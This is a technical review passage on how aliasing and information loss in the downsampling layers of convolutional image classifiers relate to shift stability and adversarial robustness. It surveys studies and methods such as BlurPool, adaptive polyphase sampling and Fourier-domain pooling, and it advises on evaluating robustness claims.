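A useful aliasing measure would predict which of several trained classifiers will withstand an attack before anyone runs it. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether a measure can do this. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* reports that its method of lowering the aliasing ratio improves robustness to attacks. It also shows that accuracy falls as the ratio rises, but only for segmentation of clean images. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) derives how aliasing in a strided convolution affects the layer's numerical stability, meaning how unevenly it stretches different inputs. Poor stability can make a network easier to attack, but it is a property of single layers before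 their activation functions.

In the closest recent attempt at prediction, Zhang and colleagues use gradients to measure a model's sensitivity, defined as how fast its predicted probabilities can change when the input moves in the worst direction. They compared this measure with two attacks on four networks for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sensitivity | Success of PGD | Success of Carlini–Wagner attack |
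|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 55.95% | 14.29% |
| ViT-Base, 16×16 patches | 0.61 | 96.97% | 39.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 89.19% | 22.97% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.18 | 94.81% | 54.55% |

The aliasing measure correctly ranks VGG16 as the hardest network to attack, but it ranks the vision transformer second, even though both attacks succeeded more often against the transformer than against ResNet-18. A ranking based on the architectures alone was less accurate and placed VGG16 second from the bottom. Four networks are too few to establish a correlation in any case, and for now the measure cannot replace testing a model with actual attacks.

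### When to trust a robustness figure

A robustness figure means little without the size of the perturbation. The anti-aliased ResNet-50 classifies 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\epsilon = 2$ and 6% at $\epsilon = 8$. A report should also state whether $\epsilon$ limits the change to each pixel value or the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and whether it is measured before or after preprocessing divides the pixel values by a standard deviation. When images of different sizes are compared, a Euclidean limit has to grow with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, to allow the same average change per pixel.

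A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 27% accuracy against FGSM at $\epsilon = 8$ and none against 20 steps of PGD. More steps make the attack stronger, but gradient-based attacks can also fail because a model's gradients are uninformative, for example if it rounds its inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that such defences gave a false sense of security until attackers approximated the missing gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that their networks avoid this problem because every operation is differentiable. Differentiability makes uninformative gradients less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they did not test their networks with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack.

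On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-50 that combined adversarial training with anti-aliasing had 57.01% accuracy on clean images and 54.43% against a single-step attack at the largest Euclidean limit. With 20 steps, its accuracy fell to 47.10%. Accuracy that barely falls as the limit grows may mean that the model is robust, or that the attack isn't finding the harmful perturbations. Raising $\epsilon$ until accuracy reaches zero, and adding an attack that uses only the model's outputs, helps distinguish these cases. If the attack without gradients succeeds more often than PGD, then PGD overestimates the model's robustness.

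The training method can matter more than the architecture. Grabinski lists four ResNet-50s for ImageNet, tested under PGD with perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel value. The ordinary network had 76.13% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. Three adversarially trained ones had between 53.83% and 63.87% on clean images and between 29.43% and 42.23% under PGD. These differences are large compared with the one or two points that separate max pooling from average pooling on CIFAR-10, so a comparison of downsampling layers is informative only if the networks were trained in the same way. The length of training also matters. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could add a little accuracy while making the network much more vulnerable.

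For the same reason, the test images should not come from the training set. As training progressed, the gradient norms shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, so a model that appears stable on its training images can still be easy to fool on new ones.

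## Deciding whether lost information is the cause

Shift, noise and adversarial tests measure how brittle a model is but don't show why. If lost information is the cause, some downsampling layer discards evidence that the correct answer depends on, and a network that kept this evidence would be less brittle after the same training. The rival explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart |
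|---|---|
| Layers discard evidence | Keeping the evidence makes the model less brittle |
| Training leaves evidence unused | The model ignores the evidence even if every layer keeps it |
| Layers change the dimension of the data | Brittleness grows as layers narrow |
| Images have far more pixels than content | Adding pixels without content makes the model more brittle |
| The useful directions are also the vulnerable ones | Removing the vulnerable directions lowers accuracy |

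### Ignoring changes that alter the true class

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two kinds of error by comparing a classifier with an oracle, such as a human judge. Let $D(x)$ be the classifier's answer for an image $x$, $o(x)$ the oracle's answer, and $x^*$ an altered image. The classifier is too sensitive if

$$D(x^*) \neq D(x) \quad \text{while} \quad o(x^*) = o(x),$$

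and too invariant if

$$D(x^*) = D(x) \quad \text{while} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x).$$

The same mistake can count as too much sensitivity or too much invariance, depending on the starting picture. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog. The classifier was too sensitive if the picture came from a tiny change to a correctly classified cat, and too invariant if it came from a large change to a correctly classified dog.

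Accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal excessive invariance. In one example, the task is to tell whether a point lies on a small sphere or on a larger one around it. A classifier that computes the radius from all coordinates but one can classify every test point correctly. Yet changing the ignored coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. Dropping an input, as plain striding does, can cause this kind of error.

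Jacobsen and colleagues built the fully invertible RevNet to test whether brittleness also occurs when no layer discards information. As with i-RevNet, the input can be recovered exactly from the features, but the network omits i-RevNet's lossy averaging and linear layer at the end. It turns an image of $d$ numbers into $d$ output numbers. The first $C$ of these, $z_s$, are the scores for the $C$ classes, and the classifier does not use the remaining $d - C$ numbers, $z_n$. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and ten classes, 774 numbers go unused. The ImageNet version had a top-1 error of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18.

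This design makes it possible to change an image while keeping the classifier's evidence fixed:

1. Run one image through the network and keep its class scores $z_s$.
2. Run a second image through the network and keep its ignored numbers $\tilde{z}_n$.
3. Combine the two and run the network backwards to get a new image, $x = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n)$.

The new image had exactly the same class probabilities as the first but looked like the second. This worked for digits and for ImageNet photographs, where all 1,000 probabilities stayed the same. An ordinary ResNet-152 has no inverse, so an optimizer altered images until their scores approximately matched those of an unrelated image. The ResNet failed in the same way, giving nearly the same scores to images that looked different.

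Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which penalizes a network for giving the correct class a low probability. The information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Cross-entropy rewards only the first part. Once one clue is enough to predict the labels of the training images, using others barely lowers the loss. The researchers tested this by training a second classifier on the ignored numbers alone. Its test error on digits was 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own scores. The evidence had therefore reached the last layer of this network, but the network's own classifier didn't use it, so lossy layers can't explain the failure.

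Their remedy trains the network to make the second classifier fail. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class and $q_\phi$ the probability that the second classifier gives it, the new loss is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_s) + \log q_\phi(y \mid z_n)\right].$$

They also added a term that encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent. The network's test error on digits stayed at 0.38%, while the second classifier's rose to 27.7%. Exchanging the ignored numbers now changed a digit's style but not its identity. But random guessing would give an error of 90%, so the ignored numbers still contained a good deal of information about the class.

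They then tested the new loss on digits with an added clue to the class. In one dataset, the clue was the position of a single added pixel, and in another, it was the background texture. The table gives the error after the researchers removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. With the clues in place, the training error was at most 0.53%.

| Network and loss | Error, pixel removed | Error, textures shuffled |
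|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, new loss | 34.73% | 59.99% |

Removing one pixel made the invertible network misclassify more than half of the digits, although the digits hadn't changed. The network was brittle because it ignored evidence that its layers had preserved. Training the same architecture with the new loss lowered the error by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test, so the loss is a partial remedy. The experiments didn't include small adversarial perturbations, so the claim in the paper's title depends on a broad definition of adversarial vulnerability that includes errors of invariance.

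### Attacking a network that loses nothing

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, tested an invertible classifier with small perturbations. Each block of their network computes $y = x + g(x)$, where $g$ multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most $c < 1$. To recover $x$ from $y$, one starts with a guess $\hat{x}$ and repeatedly replaces it with $y - g(\hat{x})$, which multiplies the error by at most $c$ each time. The original design ended in a ReLU, average pooling and a linear layer, which Bai et al. replaced with invertible operations to make the whole network one-to-one.

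On CIFAR-10, this network classified 90.00% of clean images correctly. When an attack could change each input value by up to 0.0314 (about 8/255), accuracy fell to 20.98% under FGSM and 7.71% under PGD. A network can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial attacks even without lossy layers.

An invertible network can still amplify a perturbation, because each block can stretch distances by a factor of up to $1 + c$. With $c = 0.9$, ten blocks could stretch it by up to $1.9^{10} \approx 613$ times. In the experiment, the average length of the PGD perturbations grew from 1.5 at the input to 23.9 at the output of the blocks. A smaller $c$ limits this growth but also lowered clean accuracy, to 83.31% at $c = 0.5$ and 65.72% at $c = 0.1$.

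i-RevNet has a similar weakness. The attack in *Mimic and Fool* (2019) alters an image, within a limit on each pixel value, until i-RevNet gives it nearly the same features as an image of another class, and it had a high success rate. But neither experiment compares the invertible network with a lossy one that is otherwise identical. Discarding information could therefore still make a network more or less vulnerable than it would otherwise be.

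### Does a change of dimension force near-discontinuities?

Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, a technical report, argues that adversarial examples follow from a theorem in topology:

1. A trained classifier gives every image in a dataset a different output and can produce any output in some range, so it is nearly a bijection (a one-to-one map that reaches every output).
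2. No bijection between spaces of different dimension is continuous.
3. A classifier maps thousands of pixel values to a few class scores. It is continuous, but it approximates a discontinuous map, so some nearly identical inputs must have very different outputs.

The theorem in step 2 is correct. For a map from a plane to a line, we can show this with a curve from $a$ to $b$ and a second curve that crosses it. If the map is continuous, its outputs along the first curve include every value between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. We can choose the curves so that the output at the crossing point lies strictly between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. A one-to-one map can't repeat any of the first curve's values elsewhere, so its output must jump as soon as the input leaves the crossing point along the second curve.

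But losing a dimension doesn't by itself force a jump. The projection $f(x,y) = x$ maps a plane to a line and satisfies

$$|f(x,y) - f(x',y')| = |x - x'| \leq \sqrt{(x-x')^2 + (y-y')^2},$$

so it never magnifies a change. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it maps all points with the same $x$ to the same value. Badger's conclusion therefore depends on the premise that classifiers are nearly one-to-one.

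As evidence, he reports the smallest distance between the outputs for any two images in a dataset. It was 5.35 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.92 for handwritten digits, 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CIFAR-100 without duplicates. All four are above zero, but the projection can also give distinct outputs for every point in a dataset. For example, it maps (0, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 9) to 0, 1 and 2. Distinct outputs for a finite dataset therefore don't make a map nearly one-to-one in the sense the theorem requires.

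A stronger premise would support the conclusion. Take a grid of $N \times N$ points in a plane and a map that sends them to points on a line at least $s$ apart. The outputs then span at least $s(N^2 - 1)$, but at most $2(N-1)$ grid steps connect any two points. At least one step must therefore change the output by

$$\frac{s(N^2-1)}{2(N-1)} = \frac{s(N+1)}{2}.$$

With $N = 100$, some pair of neighbours has outputs at least $50s$ apart. This result requires data that fill the input space densely, and image datasets are far too sparse. Even a grid with two values per pixel would need $2^{784}$ digit images. Classification also doesn't require keeping images of the same class far apart.

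Badger also measured how steep trained networks are. He divided the output change per unit of input change for a gradient-sign perturbation by that for a random one, and called the result the expansion ratio. At a discontinuity, the ratio would grow without limit as the perturbation shrinks. A large ratio alone isn't evidence of a discontinuity, because a function that averages 784 pixels shrinks every change yet has a ratio of about $\sqrt{784} = 28$ at every perturbation size. Only growth in the ratio as the perturbation shrinks is informative, and even that can occur when the function is steep over short distances but not close to discontinuous.

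In the experiments, the ratio grew in trained classifiers but not in an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) without narrow layers. It grew in an autoencoder that narrowed to 250 values, and grew more in one that narrowed to 125. This fits the dimension argument, but the narrower autoencoder also had eleven hidden layers rather than seven, so depth may have contributed.

Badger also trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator's ratio grew strongly after training but very little before, although its layers had the same widths throughout, which points to training as the cause. Training also raised the smallest distance between a classifier's outputs a hundredfold from 0.03, which Badger takes as a sign that the classifier had become more nearly one-to-one. But multiplying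 all the class scores by 100 would increase the distance just as much without making the classifier any closer to one-to-one. The experiments show that narrow layers and training can make networks steeper, but they don't establish the premise.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that adversarial examples also occur in random-weight networks whose hidden layers don't narrow. An earlier proof by Daniely and Shacham required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. The new proof also covers networks whose layers stay equally wide or widen, provided that the narrowest layer is not too narrow and the depth is fixed. It relies on these networks being almost linear around a typical input.

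For a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $d$ inputs and random weights, the size of the score is typically about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Moving $x$ a distance $t$ along $w$ changes the score by $t\|w\|$, so a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reverse its sign. For a 224×224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, that distance is about 0.26% of $\|x\|$. A linear function has no jumps, so adversarial examples don't require near-discontinuities. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. They also show that very deep random networks can be almost constant, in which case they have no adversarial examples.

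### Images with more pixels than content

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel arrays. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is roughly the number of independent directions in which its images vary near any one image. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimates this dimension with three methods. The estimates range from 13 to 38 for handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. Haldar, Xing and Song argue that the gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of values per image leaves a network free to behave arbitrarily in directions in which the training images never vary.

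For example, suppose we add a grey border of 372 pixels to every digit. The border is the same in every image, so during training its weights only add a constant to the score. If each border weight has a size of 0.01 and an attacker can change each pixel by 0.1, the attacker can move the score by $372 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.37$ by changing only the border, which leaves the digit fully legible.

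Haldar and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained until their weights settle into a limiting direction. In their model, the data form clusters that vary in $d$ directions within a space of $D$ dimensions, and a random offset shifts each cluster within the larger space. The trained weights are sums of training inputs, so they include these offsets. If the offsets are as large as the model allows, the per-pixel change that suffices to fool the network shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{D-d}$, while the Euclidean length of a sufficient change levels off.

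The proof requires the offsets. If the data lay in a single linear subspace, complete training would remove all the weights that point out of it. Any vulnerability in those directions would then come from stopping training early and from large starting weights.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory. Adding grey borders to handwritten-digit and Fashion-MNIST images made convolutional networks more vulnerable. The researchers also trained ResNet-18s to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose, although the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed. The border test isolates the effect of the gap better, because enlarging an image also makes each kernel cover a smaller part of the object.

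On this account, discarding information can protect a network, because a layer that removes directions in which the data don't vary also removes some of the attacker's options. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that enlarging CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels made networks more vulnerable. The account conflicts with the idea that lost information explains adversarial weakness in general, which predicts that discarding more information would make networks more vulnerable.

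### Useful directions that are also vulnerable

A downsampling layer may also discard directions that the classifier uses. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, show that networks are most vulnerable in these directions. For each class, they found the directions in which the boundary between that class and the others curves most sharply. One such direction for a CIFAR-10 network looked like a pattern of diamond stripes, and adding it faintly to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog. Adding the pattern to most other images had much the same effect.

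They then kept only the components of the images in the most curved directions. A relatively small number of directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Several kinds of adversarial perturbation were concentrated in the same curved directions. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, needed much larger perturbations when it was confined to directions of little use for classification.

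A linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$ always has this overlap, because $w$ is both the only direction it uses and the direction of the shortest attack. The experiments indicate that deep networks behave similarly.

Jetley and colleagues tested this implication by downsampling images. They shrank 2,000 ImageNet images, enlarged them back to their original width of 227 pixels and gave them to AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. They did the same with adversarial versions that DeepFool had computed for AlexNet without the resizing step. The table shows the accuracy on clean images and the share of predictions that the perturbations changed, both at their original strength and when multiplied by 3 or 10.

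| Width after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Changed, original strength | Changed, ×3 | Changed, ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no change) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

DeepFool crosses the class boundary by only a tiny margin, so a slight alteration can undo its effect. This may be why shrinking the images seems to block most of the attacks at their original strength. Multiplying the perturbations by 10 restored most of their effect, though their norm was still at most 2.4% of the images' norm. Perturbations computed within the space of the shrunken images were effective again at small sizes. Discarding fine detail lowered accuracy by up to 10 points and left the network vulnerable in the directions that remained.

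Jetley and colleagues conclude that any robustness gained by suppressing a network's response to these directions must come with a loss of accuracy. This is plausible when, as in their experiments, one removes information from the input of an already trained network. But a retrained network can learn to use other directions or to weight the same ones differently. For example, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with average pooling were more robust than strided ones at similar clean accuracy.

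### A procedure for finding the cause

For a particular model, four tests can narrow down the cause.

Investigators can sort the errors by whether the model changed its answer when the true class stayed the same, or kept its answer when the true class changed. Ordinary robustness tests find only the first kind. To look for the second kind, they can start with an image of another class and optimize it until its class scores match those of the original image.

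One way to check whether a layer loses the evidence for the correct label is to train one classifier on the layer's input and another on its output, using shifted or noisy images with their correct labels. Both classifiers are then tested on new images that the model gets wrong. If only the classifier on the input succeeds, the layer has discarded the evidence or made it harder to read, and a stronger classifier on the output can help tell which. If both succeed, the evidence survived and the error arises in later layers. This test is unreliable for adversarial perturbations, because they depend on the correct label and a classifier could learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself.

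If the layer does lose evidence, training a layer of the same shape only to preserve its input can show whether the architecture causes the loss. Spiridonov and colleagues trained such layers and found that these had higher recoverability than the classifier's own layers almost everywhere. The loss therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

Replacing the downsampling layer in two ways, and retraining the network each time, distinguishes lost information from aliasing as the cause of brittleness. i-RevNet's rearrangement of positions into channels keeps all the information but leaves each channel aliased, while a blur before the stride reduces aliasing but discards fine detail. If lost information is the cause, the rearrangement should reduce brittleness and the blur should not. If aliasing is the cause, the blur should help, while the rearrangement will help only if later layers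 learn to combine the channels. A blur also weakens fine perturbations directly, so a third network should use the same blur where no stride follows, as a control.

One test is to put a uniform border around the images, which adds pixels without adding content, and retrain the model with and without its strides. If the border makes both versions more vulnerable by a similar amount, the gap between the number of pixels and the amount of content is a more likely cause than the strides.

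The table shows how far researchers have carried out these tests.

| Result | Likely cause | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores a change of class although the last layer retains the evidence | Training objective | Jacobsen and colleagues found this for digits |
| Evidence disappears at a downsampling layer, and restoring it makes the model less brittle | Lost information | Spiridonov and colleagues measured what layers retain, but not brittleness |
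| A network without lossy layers is as brittle as a matched lossy one | Not lost information | Bai and colleagues attacked a lossless network, but no matched lossy one |
| A blur helps only when a stride follows it | Aliasing | Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba compared blurring throughout the network with blurring only the input |
| A border makes the model more vulnerable with or without strides | Gap between pixels and content | Haldar and colleagues added borders, but did not vary the strides |
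| Removing vulnerable directions lowers accuracy | Overlap of useful and vulnerable directions | Jetley and colleagues found this in trained networks |

None of these studies measured both retained evidence and brittleness in networks that differed only in one downsampling layer. Such a comparison needs several training runs per version, and the versions need similar clean accuracy and numbers of parameters. For example, the rearrangement gives the next layer four times as many input channels, so an improvement could come from the larger layer rather than the information it receives.

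## Replacing the downsampling layers

Each method in this section replaces a strided or pooling layer with another layer of the same stride. The new layer outputs no more values than the original, so any improvement can't come from giving later layers a larger feature map. The methods differ in how they handle aliasing and the image's position on the sampling grid, so each also tests a possible cause of brittleness.

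### Blurring before the stride

Zhang designed BlurPool for networks that already use max pooling or strided convolutions. It replaces stride-2 max pooling with three steps: taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result with a small fixed kernel, and keeping every second value. It replaces a strided convolution with the same convolution at stride 1, followed by the ReLU, the blur and subsampling. Average pooling is already a blur followed by subsampling, so BlurPool only replaces its kernel with a smoother one.

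For the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, taking the maximum at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring this with the weights [1, 2, 1]/4 gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. The stride then keeps 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 if the row moves by one pixel. The two outputs still differ, but less than the 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 of ordinary max pooling, and both now average 0.75. The averages match because the blur's gain, $\cos^2(\omega/2)$, is zero at $\omega = \pi$, the only frequency that the stride folds onto the average.

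Larger kernels suppress more aliasing but also weaken detail that the sparser grid could have kept. The table gives each kernel's gains for the coarse wave $\cos(\pi n/4)$ and the fine wave $\cos(3\pi n/4)$, which look alike after subsampling, and Zhang's results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Consistency is the share of images that the network assigns to the same class under two random crop shifts.

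| Blur weights | Gain, coarse wave | Gain, fine wave | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 76.16% | 89.20% |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 76.81% | 89.96% |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 76.83% | 90.91% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 77.04% | 91.31% |

Every blur raised accuracy, in this network and in the eight others that Zhang tested on ImageNet. If the loss of fine detail limited these networks, blurring should have made them less accurate. The gain in consistency was modest, and most of the instability remained. The strongest blur reduced the share of images with conflicting predictions from 10.8% to 8.7%, while doubling the depth to ResNet-101 without a blur reduced it only to 10.2%. Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on images unlike the training set and found that a one-pixel shift could still change the top class up to 20% of the time.

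BlurPool improved consistency more in networks trained without shifted images. In a VGG network for CIFAR-10 trained this way, a kernel of seven weights raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. When the training images were shifted, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, while accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

The blur also helped with image changes other than shifts. ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, fog and compression. The strongest blur lowered ResNet-50's average error on it from 60.6% to 58.1%. The error fell by more than four points for Gaussian noise and for pixelation but rose slightly for motion blur. Reduced aliasing could explain these results, but so could the blur's direct weakening of fine patterns.

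In the VGG network, the largest blur kernel made a forward pass 12.3% slower. Removing the strides instead would multiply the computation in successive blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for kernels of five weights. The training loss rewards correct classification but does not directly penalize a blur for becoming less smooth.

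### Where to blur, and how much

A fixed kernel blurs a sharp edge as much as a repetitive texture, even when only the texture aliases. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2020) describes a network that predicts a separate kernel for every position and group of channels, so it can blur strongly in one place and hardly at all in another.

Predicting the blur kernels is a sensible repair but a poor causal test. In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) object that the predicted kernels add trainable weights and nonlinearities, so if the network does better, its greater capacity may be the reason. They also point out that the first convolution of a ResNet has kernels large enough to learn an anti-aliasing filter, while the 1×1 convolutions in the strided shortcuts read one position at a time and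 so cannot average neighbours, whatever their weights.

The position of the blur matters too. Blurring the input image heavily enough to prevent any later aliasing would leave no fine detail for any layer to use. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) recommends blurring immediately before the subsampling, so that the features can respond to fine detail first. This allows the blur to come before or after the trainable convolution, or to do the subsampling itself and leave the convolution to work on the smaller map, where each kernel covers a larger area.

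The best of the four arrangements in that study put the blur after the convolution. One suggested reason is that, during training, the gradients pass backwards through the blur, which smooths them before they reach the convolution's weights. A blur can therefore improve a network by changing how it learns or how much of the image each kernel covers, as well as by reducing aliasing.

### Choosing the grid from the image

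A ReLU after the stride can undo the stability that a blur provides, as in the earlier example of the single bright pixel. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, explain why more blurring can't fix this. The ReLU acts on each value separately, so applying it after the subsampling gives the same result as applying it before. It adds fine detail that the stride then folds, and a second blur can't remove that detail once it has been folded.

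Their alternative, adaptive polyphase sampling, accepts the aliasing and changes the grid. For a layer with stride $s$, it works as follows:

1. Split the feature map into the $s^2$ grids that the stride could keep. With stride 2 there are four, $y_{ij}(n_1, n_2) = x(2n_1 + i,\ 2n_2 + j)$ with $i$ and $j$ equal to 0 or 1.
2. Compute the Euclidean norm of each grid over all channels together.
3. Keep the grid with the largest norm. In a residual block, use the same grid in the shortcut.

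The earlier row (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) contains the grids 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1. The layer keeps the second because it has the larger norm. If the row shifts by one pixel, the grids swap positions and the layer again outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. The output is stable but still aliased, since its average is 1 and the average before subsampling was 0.75.

Keeping the odd positions of a row is the same as moving the row by one pixel and keeping the even ones. Choosing a grid at every stride is therefore equivalent to moving the whole image and running the ordinary network on it. With five strides of 2, the move is between 0 and 31 pixels along each axis. The image's content determines the move, so a cyclically shifted copy ends up in the same position relative to the grid, and global average pooling removes the effect of any remaining shift. This holds for any weights, which explains why Chaman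 and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency even before training.

The network therefore aliases as much and discards as many values as before, but whole-pixel shifts no longer affect it. Aliasing and lost information make a network brittle under such shifts only if the sampling grid also stays fixed while the image moves.

The choice of grid also hardly matters, as long as the rule for choosing it doesn't depend on the image's position. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.90% when the layer kept the grid with the smallest norm and 94.03% when it kept the one with the largest norm, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

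The table gives results for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images. The first two results columns are for networks whose convolutions wrap around at the edges, and the last is for ordinary zero padding and shifted crops.

| Downsampling | Accuracy | Consistency, cyclic shifts | Consistency, crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.96% | 90.88% | 90.81% |
| Blur with five weights | 94.28% | 98.19% | 95.13% |
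| Adaptive grid | 93.97% | 100% | 95.12% |
| Adaptive grid and blur | 94.48% | 100% | 96.25% |

Under crop shifts, the adaptive grid did no better than the blur in this network. New pixels enter at the border, and each layer spreads their influence further into the image, so the two versions no longer contain the same grids. Feature maps with odd sizes cause a similar problem. With 30×30 images, consistency under cyclic shifts was 98.13%, and an additional blur raised it to 99.26%.

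Training on shifted images removed the gain in accuracy. The ordinary ResNet-18 then reached 94.33% and the version with an adaptive grid and a small blur reached 94.61%, a difference within the variation between runs. But the adaptive network remained stable on unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test images upside down, consistency was 84.94% for the ordinary network trained on shifts, 89.21% for the blurred one and still 100% for the adaptive one.

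On ImageNet, the adaptive grid raised a ResNet-18's consistency under cyclic shifts from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%, again without training on shifted images. A forward pass took 11.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2.

Perfect stability is of little use by itself, since a network that always outputs zero also has it. This observation led Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), to learn the selection rule from data instead of using the norm.

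Networks that output an image need a further change, because the layer's output doesn't move by the same amount as its input. When a row moves by one pixel, the output stays still if the layer had kept the even grid, but moves by one coarse pixel, or two original pixels, if it had kept the odd grid. The sequel by Chaman and Dokmanić, *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021), therefore pairs the layer with an upsampling layer whose grid also shifts with the input.

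### Removing high frequencies in the Fourier domain

FLC pooling eliminates aliasing within the downsampling step by keeping only the frequencies that the sparser grid can represent. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) uses the same idea and proves that it is the optimal anti-aliasing method for reconstruction. It is optimal because squared error adds up separately over frequencies, so among all signals without high frequencies, the one closest to the original keeps every low frequency unchanged.

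A sharp cut in frequency has a side effect, since it leaves ripples beside every edge in the image. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, soften the cut. Their method, ASAP, first multiplies the $N$ frequencies along each axis by a Hamming window,

$$H(n) = \alpha - (1-\alpha)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{25}{46},$$

with frequency zero in the middle, at $n = N/2$. It then keeps the middle half, from $N/4$ to $3N/4$, and transforms back. The window equals 1 at frequency zero and 0.54 at the cut, so the jump there is about half as large. They also found that repeated Fourier transforms in PyTorch slowly moved the picture sideways, which they corrected by alternating the order of rows and columns.

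On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the aliasing measure averaged 0.26 for max pooling, 0.17 for striding and zero for both FLC pooling and ASAP. If aliasing caused adversarial weakness, networks with FLC pooling or ASAP should resist attacks better. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, averaged over five runs. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

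| Network | APGD, ordinary | APGD, FLC | APGD, ASAP | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, FLC | Corrupted, ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.49% | 74.17% | 75.06% | 76.93% | 78.59% | 78.68% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.36% | 66.30% | 71.24% | 77.08% | 79.33% | 79.90% |
| Preact-ResNet-18 | 68.75% | 65.95% | 67.98% | 75.67% | 78.34% | 78.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.55% | 77.65% | 78.24% | 71.33% | 71.43% | 71.57% |

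Preact-ResNet-18, which applies its activation functions before its convolutions, gained nothing against APGD from FLC pooling or ASAP, although its accuracy on corrupted images rose by about three points. The other three networks gained 1.9 to 2.7 points from ASAP. In the wide ResNet, FLC pooling and ASAP both had zero aliasing in the downsampling layers, but their accuracy under attack differed by five points, with the ordinary network's accuracy in between. The amount of aliasing in these layers therefore can't determine adversarial accuracy. The attacks were also probably very weak, since the ordinary ResNet-50 of Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba kept only 12% accuracy when each pixel could change by 2/255.

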